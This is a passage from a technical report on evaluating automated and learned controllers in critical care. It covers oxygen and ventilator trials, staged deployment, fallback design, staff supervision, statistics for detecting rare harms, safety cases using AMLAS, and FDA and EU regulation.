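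But equally good conventional care can't be the whole explanation, because the conventional and closed-loop groups scored differently on ventilation quality. Either the measured patients were unusual or the zones have little to do with recovery.

The mix of patients probably diluted any benefit too. About half the adults in ACTiVE were on a ventilator because of a cardiac arrest or a neurological problem, and their survival depends more on the condition of the brain than on fine adjustments to ventilation. The trial was also less sensitive than planned. Its investigators had assumed a standard deviation of 9 ventilator-free days, but 37% of patients died and scored zero, so it was probably nearer 12. That raises the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect from 1.5 days to about 2.

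Low statistical power is the main limitation of FiO2-C. König and colleagues calculated that 1,000 babies would give the trial only a 38% chance of detecting the effect it was looking for, a reduction from 50% to 44%. That reduction is an odds ratio of 0.79, well inside the interval of 0.65 to 1.24, so the trial rules out neither the benefit its investigators hoped for nor a moderate harm. In 2024 they were still collecting data on a second main outcome, death or disability at two years. Williams and colleagues cite one unit that compared children born before and after it introduced automatic control and found no significant difference in development at two years.

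The devices may also differ. FiO2-C used three types of ventilator. In LMU Munich's *Automated ventilation systems in neonatology* (2026), the neonatologist Andreas Flemmer says that the type his unit uses cut dangerous lung complications by 35%. The comparison is fair, because the analysis plan had listed ventilator type as a subgroup and each hospital randomised its own babies. But lung disease fell by only about 6% across the whole trial, so the other two devices together must have achieved little or nothing. With three devices and several outcomes, one good result can easily be luck. Flemmer's result is a reason to test that algorithm again and to avoid treating "automatic oxygen control" as a single treatment.

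### Equal outcomes with less work

If patients do equally well and staff have less to do, the hospital still gains. *Closed-loop automated oxygen control in late preterm and term, ventilated infants* (Kaltsogianni, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 40 babies in which nurses made a median of 10.5 manual oxygen changes per baby under manual control and none under automatic control. Physician's Weekly's *Analyzing the utilization of automated ventilation mode in COPD* reports a similar drop for INTELLiVENT-ASV, from 6.8 manual adjustments to 1.2. The time saved is valuable because nurses can use it to reposition a patient, talk to a family or notice that someone is frightened, and no controller measures these parts of patient welfare.

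The argument depends on outcomes being equal, and a trial that finds no difference has not shown that they are. In ACTiVE, the hazard ratio for death was 1.04, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.25, which is equivalent to between about four fewer and about seven more deaths per 100 patients. This interval does not support The Bottom Line's conclusion that the trial establishes the safety of automated modes.

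In a non-inferiority trial, the investigators state beforehand how much worse the new treatment could be and still be acceptable, then test whether the data rule out anything worse. With mortality near 37%, ruling out two extra deaths per 100 would take about 9,100 patients per group. UK-ROX, with 16,500 patients in total, only just ruled out a difference that large. A hospital that adopts a closed loop to save work therefore accepts some uncertainty about its effect on deaths, and should state how much.

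Fewer adjustments may not mean less work, either. In its press release on SAVE-O2 AI, a trial of automatically adjusted oxygen in 300 adults, CU Anschutz announced reduced clinician workload but also said that future studies will examine workload. The case report *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* describes a child with an automatic insulin pump whose family's work shifted from giving insulin to watching the system and dealing with its mistakes.

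The trials also tested automatic control on wards with ordinary staffing. If a hospital employs fewer nurses because automation saves time, its patients receive a different treatment from the one tested, with fewer people to notice when the control loop fails.

### Four stages before full control

Neither trial tested a learned policy that chooses its own targets. In ACTiVE, presets supplied the targets and clinicians could override them. In FiO2-C, each hospital used its written SpO2 range, between 87% and 95%, for both groups. Because people chose these targets, the results provide little evidence about a policy whose reward determines them instead. Such a policy should start with no control and be given more in stages, as its performance justifies it.

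The table gives criteria for moving forward or back between stages. Its numbers are examples, and each hospital's clinicians and safety committee should set their own before the stage begins.

| Stage | Begin when | Stop or step back when |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running: the system makes recommendations that nobody at the bedside sees | It has passed tests on records and in simulation, and its hard limits work on the hospital's own equipment | Data are missing or belong to the wrong patient, the software fails, or reviewers judge any recommendation dangerous |
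| Advice: a clinician accepts or rejects each recommendation | 300 consecutive patients have passed without a dangerous recommendation | Patients do worse on any listed harm, or staff accept deliberately wrong advice in drills |
| Supervised closed loop: the system changes settings with trained staff close by | A randomised trial of the advice shows no sign of harm, and staff have practised taking over | The device causes one serious injury, low oxygen exceeds a preset limit, or staff take over too slowly |
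| Wider use: the system runs on ordinary wards | A trial has ruled out an agreed increase in deaths, and every ward has a working fallback | Deaths, incidents or overrides rise, or someone changes the software, the sensor or the type of patient |

*Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) defines silent running as connecting the system to live equipment and data without letting it affect care. It is cheap and can expose faults that tests on tidy old records miss, such as a reading that arrives ten minutes late. Each hospital has to do its own silent run because a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another, as an expert says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that silent trials have had less attention than computer testing or formal trials.

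Running a system silently can't show how patients respond to its choices. Suppose it recommends an FiO2 of 40% and the nurse, who can't see the recommendation, leaves the setting at 60%. An hour later, the patient has been on 60%, so the system's next recommendation starts from the nurse's decision. Reviewers can judge single recommendations in a silent trial, but they won't see a slow drift over many steps, like the one in the insulin experiments.

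Advice is the first stage that can change what happens to patients, so it is the first that needs random assignment. The hospital should record the reason each time clinicians reject the advice, and the designers should correct any fault these reasons reveal in the objective before the system controls anything.

The oxygen trials offer rules to copy for the supervised loop. In FiO2-C, the monitoring committee reviewed deaths and complications after 50, 100, 200 and 300 babies, then after every further 200. Critical Care Reviews' *Autonomous Oxygen Titration for Maintaining Normoxemia in Acutely Ill Adults* (2026) describes a single safety review in SAVE-O2 AI, which checked for excess hypoxemia (low blood oxygen) after about 150 patients. Staff in that trial also ended automatic control for any patient who needed more than 15 litres of oxygen a minute or a stronger form of breathing support.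 A learned policy should begin by controlling one setting, with a limit on how far it can move that setting in an hour.

Wider use needs its own monitoring. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, recommend continuous monitoring that puts patient outcomes ahead of narrow performance measures. Hospitals can also introduce the system on wards in random order, which gives them a comparison group until the rollout ends. If the manufacturer retrains the policy, the new version should go back to silent running.

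### Sensor loss, fallback and alarms

A clinician may recognise and ignore a false reading, but a closed-loop controller acts on it unless programmed to recognise the fault, as *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* points out.

In SAVE-O2 AI, one patient's probe gave a poor signal during sleep, the device raised the oxygen to its maximum of 15 litres a minute, and the patient later had a nosebleed. The investigators then required humidified oxygen at flows above 8 litres a minute. Humidifying the oxygen protects the nose but does not make the controller less likely to respond to a bad signal.

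A fallback mode is the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control. The right state depends on the treatment. In *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, a protocol for an insulin trial, the pump returns to a preprogrammed rate within 30 minutes of losing the glucose sensor. While the sensor works, the pump suspends insulin if glucose falls to 4.3 mmol/L (77 mg/dL) or is dropping fast. Patients also compare the sensor with a finger-prick test twice a day and recalibrate if it reads more than 3.0 mmol/L too high, because high readings lead the pump to give too much insulin.

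A ventilator can't stop when its controller loses the sensor signal, and holding the last setting can be dangerous. For example, the simple oxygen controller might have a target of 94%, a gain of 0.5 and an FiO2 of 40% when the probe slips and reads 80%. The controller then adds 7 percentage points per cycle, so FiO2 reaches 75% after five cycles. If the signal then disappears and the device holds its last setting, the patient stays on 75%. The device should instead return to the typical setting from before the signal deteriorated, sound an alarm, and leave the next decision to staff.

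*Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* explains that a lost pressure signal, an unstable algorithm and a pump that responds late can all produce the same dangerous blood pressure. Each needs a different remedy, so engineers should trigger all three faults and check how the device responds. Some patients also need manual control from the start. In NICE's *Expert comments* on a closed-loop oxygen device, one specialist says that hospitals need manual oxygen control available alongside the device for people with poor circulation to the skin.

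The SAVE-O2 AI device sounded its alarms only in the patient's room, where staff might not hear them, so each patient wore a second oximeter connected to the hospital's central monitors. The second oximeter also gave an independent check on the first. Automatic control raised time in range by 28 percentage points when measured by the oximeter that controlled the device, but by only 14 when measured by the hospital's. The benefit was real, but half of the apparent improvement showed up only on the sensor the controller used. Any trial of closed-loop control should measure its results with a sensor the controller doesn't use.

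The system that Kaltsogianni and colleagues used also sounds an alarm when FiO2 rises 30% above the baby's baseline, which can reveal that the lungs are failing even when SpO2 is steady.

### How well people supervise a machine

Every stage relies on a person noticing a problem and taking over. According to RegDesk, the US FDA's non-binding guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), names two human weaknesses: automation bias and complacency (checking a machine less often because one trusts it).

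Good automation makes complacency more likely. In the trial by Kaltsogianni and colleagues, the 10.5 manual changes also gave nurses occasions to look at the baby and think about oxygen. Most babies under automatic control had no manual changes, so their nurses did not get these prompts. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* makes a similar point about insulin pumps and argues that future devices must therefore do more to detect their own faults.

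Adding alarms can make matters worse, because people respond more slowly to an alarm they have learned is usually wrong. In a small closed-loop test of ten infusion sets, that study's detector for failed insulin tubing caught both failures but raised 0.32 false alarms a day. If each set lasted three days, users would have had about five false alarms for every real one.

Skills also fade. Clinicians interviewed for *A qualitative study of clinician attitudes towards closed-loop systems* worried that people with diabetes would forget how to manage without the loop and then have to do so when it failed. A similar problem among hospital staff ended Leiden University Medical Center's *Comparison of Oxygen Controllers in Preterm InfanTs*, a trial of two algorithms. Babies were joining so slowly that the hospital could no longer guarantee its staff's competence with one of the ventilators.

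Takeovers may be rarer still. If a loop needs one every 1,000 patient-days, a unit running ten loops will have one about every 100 days, and a nurse on duty a fifth of the time will see one about every 16 months. With takeovers that rare, staff will need practice to stay quick at them.

This evidence is thin, consisting of a few small studies, one stopped trial and the opinions of experienced people. It doesn't include a measurement of how long a nurse takes to notice that a control loop has gone wrong, which is the figure a hospital most needs. The hospital can measure this in drills by feeding a false signal to a device on a mannequin during an ordinary shift and timing the response. If a patient could be harmed in three minutes and staff take eight to respond, the device needs an automatic limit because staff can't be relied on to step in soon enough.

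Staff should be able to override the loop with one action, and the device should record who overrode it and why. Critical Care Reviews notes that SAVE-O2 AI's results did not include the number of overrides. That number matters because a loop that staff corrected ten times a day could have the same time in range as one they never touched.

### Harms too rare for a trial

Suppose a software fault kills one patient in every 5,000. ACTiVE analysed 602 patients in its closed-loop group, and the chance that none of them would meet the fault is:

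$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{5000}\right)^{602} \approx 0.89$$

The table repeats the calculation for other rates and gives the number of patients needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

| True rate of the harm | Chance that 602 patients include no case | Patients needed to see one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.2% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 55% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 89% | 15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94% | 30,000 |

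The last column is about three divided by the rate. By the same rule, if a harm has not occurred in *n* patients, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. The example given for leaving silent running, 300 patients without a dangerous recommendation, therefore shows only that probably fewer than about 1% of patients would get one.

Seeing a case is enough only if everyone can tell that the device caused it. Many extremely preterm babies die whatever their treatment, so a death caused by the controller may look like any other. The investigators then have to compare death rates, and the number of patients they need in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ is roughly:

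$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

In FiO2-C, 9% of babies died. To detect a rise to 10%, a trial would need about 27,000 babies, or 13,500 per group. König and colleagues estimate that about 25,000 babies are born this early in Europe each year. FiO2-C took more than five years to enrol 1,082 babies.

The four software incidents "without apparent harm" are weak evidence that such incidents are safe. If all four occurred among the 539 babies assigned to automatic control, the rate was about 1 incident per 135 babies. If one such incident in 50 were fatal, about 1 baby in 6,700 would die of a software fault, and a trial of this size would have a 92% chance of recording no such death.

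Incidents are easier to count than deaths because there are more of them. Hospitals can look for the events that come before an injury, such as a controller raising oxygen for ten minutes in response to a signal that later proved false, or an alarm that nobody answered. One hospital may see only a few a year and attribute each to bad luck, so a national body has to collect the reports. Each report should include the device's log, because a doctor investigating a death on the ward has no other way to find out what the controller was responding to.

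## Making and judging the safety case

By the end of a trial, a controller's developers have a list of harms, a reward formula, scores from old records, simulation results and perhaps a proof. Someone still has to decide whether all of this justifies using the controller on patients. A safety case sets out the reasoning for that decision as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts a definition that limits each case to "a given application in a given operating environment". A case written for a unit with one nurse per patient therefore doesn't cover a ward with one nurse for eight patients.

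### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the controller never lets FiO2 fall below 30%". Evidence is something a reviewer can check, such as a log of 10,000 simulated runs in which FiO2 stayed above 30%. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here, it would have to explain why the simulated faults resemble those a real ventilator will have. Developers often leave the argument out because it seems obvious to them, so a reviewer should ask for it first.

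Many engineers draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols. The main claim is at the top, narrower claims branch off below it, and each branch ends in evidence.

The main claim in a safety case for a learned controller depends on at least three others: that the equipment carries out the policy's commands, that the policy pursues its objective, and that the objective serves the patient. A case that supports only the first two covers verification but not validation, so it could approve an oxygen controller that targets the blood oxygen range in which more preterm babies died.

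A rough calculation shows why the claim about the objective needs its own evidence. Suppose reviewers are 99% confident in the equipment, 95% confident in the policy and 60% confident in the objective, and their doubts are independent. Their confidence that all three claims hold is:

$$0.99 \times 0.95 \times 0.60 \approx 0.56$$

More testing of the policy might raise the second figure to 99.9%, but that would raise the total only to 0.59. Evidence that raised confidence in the objective to 80% would bring the total to 0.75. Nobody can measure these percentages precisely, but even rough estimates show where more work would help most.

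### A short case for a learned ventilator controller

A hypothetical learned policy adjusts PEEP and FiO2 every hour for adults with ARDS. Clinicians set the tidal volume and can override the policy at any time. The main claim of the safety case is that the policy is safe enough for supervised use in one intensive care unit with one nurse per patient. The table gives a shortened version of the case.

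| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective serves the patient | Former patients and clinicians agreed the list of harms. In a trial, the controller raised the score without increasing deaths or sedation beyond agreed limits | Nobody followed patients for more than 90 days, so later disability is unknown | Clinicians who can't see the scores consistently prefer lower-scoring courses of treatment |
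| The policy pursues the objective in these patients | It scored well on past records and in two simulators | The records include few patients who also had a brain injury | It scores badly in a group that the unit treats |
| The equipment carries out the commands within fixed limits | A proof covers the limits, and engineers tested faults on the unit's own ventilators | The proof assumes sensor delays of under 60 seconds | Delays on the unit exceed 60 seconds |
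| Staff correct failures in time | Nurses took over within two minutes in drills | All the drills took place by day | Night staff take longer than the patient can tolerate |

New findings can defeat a claim by showing that it is false, as a rise in deaths would, or by showing that the evidence doesn't support it. If the trial turned out to have measured time in range with the same oximeter that steered the controller, the claim might still be true, but the trial result would no longer be good evidence for it.

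A safety case that uses simulation results also needs an argument that the patient model is valid for its intended use. *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation* (2026) assesses a model for one specific use, a hypothetical virtual trial of a weaning protocol. The protocol is based on SmartCare/PS, a commercial system for taking patients off the ventilator gradually. It adjusts the pressure that supports each breath, so the model has to predict how patients respond to that pressure. The controller in the table changes PEEP and FiO2, so its developers would have to validate the model again for those settings.

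### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* supplements it for medical use. The example here applies the six stages of AMLAS to an imaginary model that advises when to remove a patient's breathing tube.

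1. **Scope.** The team takes the safety requirements for the whole system and decides which ones the model must meet. One might be that the system must not advise removing the tube from a patient who can't breathe without it. If a nurse checks the advice, the model may carry less of the burden, but the team has to allow for automation bias.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns each requirement into something measurable. For example, at least 90% of the patients the model calls ready must stay off the ventilator for 48 hours. A model could pass by choosing only the healthiest patients, so the team also needs a limit on how long it may delay everyone else.
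3. **Data.** The team checks that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model for predicting kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly from men (93.6%).
4. **Learning.** Developers train several candidate models, test them on data they did not use for training, and record why they chose one.
5. **Verification.** The team tests the chosen model on a separate set of data, which other people have collected to make it fail. The developers must not see these data beforehand, or they could correct the individual examples without fixing the underlying fault.
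6. **Deployment.** The team connects the model to the rest of the system and tests them together. This can reveal faults such as a slow computer delivering good advice too late.

Each stage produces part of the written argument, and a failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues at York apply this thinking to ventilator weaning. They explain that concrete safety requirements are harder to write for an opaque model because it is hard to tell what the model has learned. They used a weaning model to test whether explanation tools, which show how much each input affected a recommendation, can supply evidence of safety. They concluded that the tools are valuable but can't establish safety by themselves. Suppose a tool showed that the model relied heavily on the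 time of day, because staff in the records usually removed tubes in the morning. Reviewers would have found a real fault. But if the tool showed only sensible-looking inputs, they still wouldn't know whether the model had weighed them correctly, or whether earlier removal was good for the patient.

Tom Lawton, an intensive care consultant and one of the paper's co-authors, has a practical reason to want explanations. According to the University of York's *Who decides when AI is safe enough?*, he tries an automated weaning system every few weeks but has never left it running for more than four hours, because it eventually does something he can't make sense of and he turns it off. This is only one doctor's experience, but it matters for any safety case that relies on supervision, because patients get little benefit from a controller that staff keep turning off. Supervision also does little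 to protect patients if staff have stopped questioning the controller.

AMLAS leaves a gap in the area this report addresses, setting the right objective. Hawkins and colleagues assume that the requirements given to the model are correct, and leave it to the safety case for the whole system to justify them. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that the safety requirements in AMLAS always rest on the model's performance and robustness. A model can meet both kinds of requirement and still have the wrong objective. Hawkins and colleagues do warn that relying too much on a single measure can produce a system that passes its tests but behaves in unintended ways.

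The method also focuses on supervised learning, in which each training example comes with a correct answer. A learned ventilator policy is trained with a reward instead. Its developers can still use the AMLAS stages, but they should add the reward formula to the second stage and test the formula as thoroughly as the model.

### The AI Clinician's safety study

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, the learned sepsis policy, in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Doctors disagree about the best dose of fluids or vasopressors, but the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* explains that some choices are widely recognised as harmful, such as giving more fluid to a patient who already has too much. Festor's team consulted clinical experts and published research to define four such choices, two that undertreat the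 patient and two that overtreat.

The table shows how often each situation arose among 984,269 decision points in the records, and how often clinicians made the choice the team had defined as unsafe. Blood pressure here means the average pressure in the arteries. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid the patient has.

| Situation | Unsafe choice | Times the situation arose | Clinicians made the unsafe choice |
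|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| Blood pressure above 95 mmHg | Highest dose of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest dose of fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

The original AI Clinician made fewer unsafe choices than clinicians in three of the four situations. In the third row of the table, the difference could have been due to chance. Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points from the reward for each unsafe choice and retrained the policy. Clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe choices in total, the original policy made 20,079, and the retrained policy made 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians. (The clinicians' counts in the four situations add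 up to exactly 1,000 more than their stated total, so either some choices count under two headings or one of the figures contains a slip.)

Changing the reward helped, but the retrained policy still made 88% as many of these choices as the clinicians did. Festor and colleagues describe such decisions as "obviously" dangerous, so this is a weak result for a safety requirement. The penalty still allowed the policy to choose a dangerous action if the expected reward was high enough. If survival scores +100 and death −100, as in VentAI's reward, and discounting is ignored, the policy would accept a 30-point penalty whenever it estimated that the unsafe choice would raise the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points. The policy may also have been unable to distinguish some patients, because the original AI Clinician gives everyone in the same state the same recommendation.

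A hard limit would block all of these choices, but some of them may be good care. Clinicians sometimes raise blood pressure after a bleed around the brain. Festor and colleagues found that the patients whose low blood pressure went untreated tended to be less ill, so doctors may have chosen not to treat it. The data probably still included some patients near the end of life. *Artificial intelligence in health care* adds that a single blood pressure target is increasingly hard to defend in sepsis, and a single danger threshold has the same weakness. The software could instead block the choice until a clinician confirms it and gives a reason.

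These doubts also affect the comparison with clinicians. Jia and colleagues note that developers often use human performance as the "gold standard" when they can't define safety directly. Doing slightly better than clinicians isn't reassuring if the 54% figures reflect poor care. If the figures instead reflect good judgement, the AI Clinician may have scored better by departing from that judgement.

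The study's estimated scores also need caution. The original policy scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the clinicians 0. On a scale from −100 to +100, a score of 0 would mean that about half the clinicians' patients died, but mortality in the AI Clinician's earlier test was 22.5%. Either the scale is different or the estimates are unreliable. Festor and colleagues did not measure what happened to patients after safe and unsafe choices, so the study supports the claim that the policy avoids some listed errors more often than clinicians do, but not the claim that the objective serves the patient.

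### What the device standards require of the objective

Most rules for medical devices concern the software, the tests and the paperwork, but some of them also apply to the objective.

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, reduces the risks, and keeps checking them once the device is on sale. The standard covers a wrong target as long as someone lists it as a hazard. Manufacturers must reduce risk through safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, then warnings and training. A manufacturer that knows its reward doesn't account for overstretched lungs should therefore try to change the reward or add a limit before telling nurses to watch for the problem. The standard leaves the manufacturer to decide how much risk is acceptable, so a reviewer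 should ask who decided and why.

IEC 60601-1-10, the standard for physiological closed-loop controllers, requires the manufacturer to specify how fast the controller responds, how far it overshoots, and how closely it then stays on target. The manufacturer must also analyse disturbances, such as another drug that changes the patient's response. These requirements mostly serve to verify that the controller performs as specified, and do not test whether the target was well chosen.

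The FDA recommends both standards in its 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices and adds several points that bear directly on the objective:

- The manufacturer should explain how the device's method differs from current care, for example if clinicians assess the whole patient and the device uses one measurement.
- An oxygen controller's real aim is to control saturation in arterial blood, so the manufacturer should establish how well SpO2 represents it across the intended patients. An oximeter that is accurate enough for monitoring may not be accurate enough to steer treatment.
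- The manufacturer should state whether the device chooses its own therapeutic target.
- The risk analysis should include the treatment's other effects on the body, beyond the variable it controls.
- If the controller follows rules from a clinical study but applies them more often than the study did, the manufacturer should consider what the faster pace might change.

The guidance largely leaves out machine learning. The FDA asks manufacturers to discuss learned controllers with it before applying, and to describe the model, the training process and the patients in the data. The reward is part of the training process, so a complete description should include it.

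Learned controllers raise another problem because their manufacturers may want to retrain them. In December 2024 the FDA finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. In January 2025 the FDA also issued broader draft guidance on AI-enabled devices throughout their working life.

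A plan of this kind suits retraining on new data with the same reward. Changing the reward is riskier, because tests based on the new reward would share its mistakes. A reviewer should insist that the plan include tests of outcomes that the reward doesn't measure, and should require a new safety case for any change to the objective.

### EU rules and their new dates

In the EU, a learned ventilator controller falls under two sets of rules. The medical device regulation, which already applies, requires the risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. Clinical benefit must be defined by outcomes that are meaningful, measurable and relevant to patients. A manufacturer that relies on time in range therefore has to link it to such an outcome, and the ACTiVE and FiO2-C trials suggest this is difficult.

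The AI Act adds duties on risk management, data, human oversight and record-keeping for high-risk systems. It also requires technical documents to state "what the system is designed to optimise for", which is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a description of the reward itself.

Those duties do not apply to medical devices yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing products were late. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date for most AI-enabled medical devices is 2 August 2028, a year later than before, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*. The date for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment and access to essential services,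 is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A hospital buying a learned controller before August 2028 should still ask for the documents.

Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which is one basis for classifying AI inside a product as high-risk. The definition now depends on the purpose the provider gives the system, and excludes AI intended solely for aims such as performance optimisation, efficiency or automation. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the exemption covers such functions only if their failure would not endanger health or safety, a condition that a ventilator controller could not meet. A vendor might still describe software that runs a hospital's air supply as an energy saver, so a reviewer should look at what the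 software controls as well as its stated purpose.

The rules may change again. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that manufacturers must follow both the AI Act and the device rules. It adds that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the device rules the main framework. Several member states favour a single framework, according to Agence Europe's *EU member states support simplification of rules but are awaiting adjustments*. In June 2026 the Council of the EU reported that the proposal needed more work. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported in late November 2026 that the European Parliament would vote on it in December.

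### Criticisms of safety cases

The best-known criticism of safety cases is that they are prone to confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork. Leveson, who helped develop STPA, has argued that engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

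Supporters reply that a written case makes assumptions visible, so that others can challenge them. Without one, reviewers have to guess how the test results fit together. AMLAS also includes some protection against bias, such as the hidden data collected to make the model fail. These are good replies, but they hold only if someone independent challenges the case. Festor and colleagues included developers of both the AI Clinician and AMLAS. They were open about the study's limits, but a hospital would need a review by people with no stake in either.

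Critics also say that teams write the argument after finishing the design, when changes are harder to make. Festor and colleagues warn against treating safety as a "post hoc bolt-on", although their own study came four years after the AI Clinician's publication. Their analysis did lead them to change the reward, which a safety case written only for show would not have done. A reviewer can therefore ask what the developers changed because of the safety case.

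A large volume of evidence can also hide weak reasoning. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a car's pedestrian braking system, notes that the AMLAS process produces 34 pieces of evidence. A reviewer could tick off all 34 without asking whether the requirement behind them was right.

The claim that the objective serves patients is especially prone to bias, because a controller that optimises a measure will nearly always produce good results on it. Before seeing any results, the developers should write down which findings would make them abandon the claim. A separate team should then write the case that the objective harms patients, and the reviewer should read it alongside the developers' case.

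### Questions for the reviewer

Any answer in the right-hand column should stop approval for automatic control. A hospital could still let the system run silently while the developers fix the problem.

| Question | Answer that should stop approval |
|---|---|
| Which patients, equipment and staffing does the case cover? | "Any ventilated patient", or a group that the tests left out |
| What exactly is the objective, including every weight, limit and discount? | The manufacturer won't disclose it, or the code differs from the document |
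| Which harms does the objective leave out, and who watches for each? | "The clinician monitors the patient", with no named sign to look for and no response time |
| Who decided how much each harm counts? | Only the engineers, or nobody can say how many extra deaths the weights would accept for a given benefit |
| How do you know that a higher score means a better outcome? | The only evidence is the score itself, or agreement with past care |
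| What happened when you optimised the objective as hard as you could? | Nobody tried, or simulated patients came to harm and the developers changed only the training |
| Do the results hold for each group of patients, using a sensor that the controller doesn't use? | Nobody checked, or a group has too little evidence and the controller would treat it anyway |
| Can staff take over before a failure harms the patient? | Nobody timed them, or they were too slow and the device has no automatic safeguard |
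| Who tried to prove the case wrong, and what changed as a result? | Only the design team reviewed it |
| Which findings would make you withdraw the controller? | "None", or the developers chose them after seeing the results |
| What happens when you retrain the policy or change the target? | The manufacturer can change the objective without validating it again |
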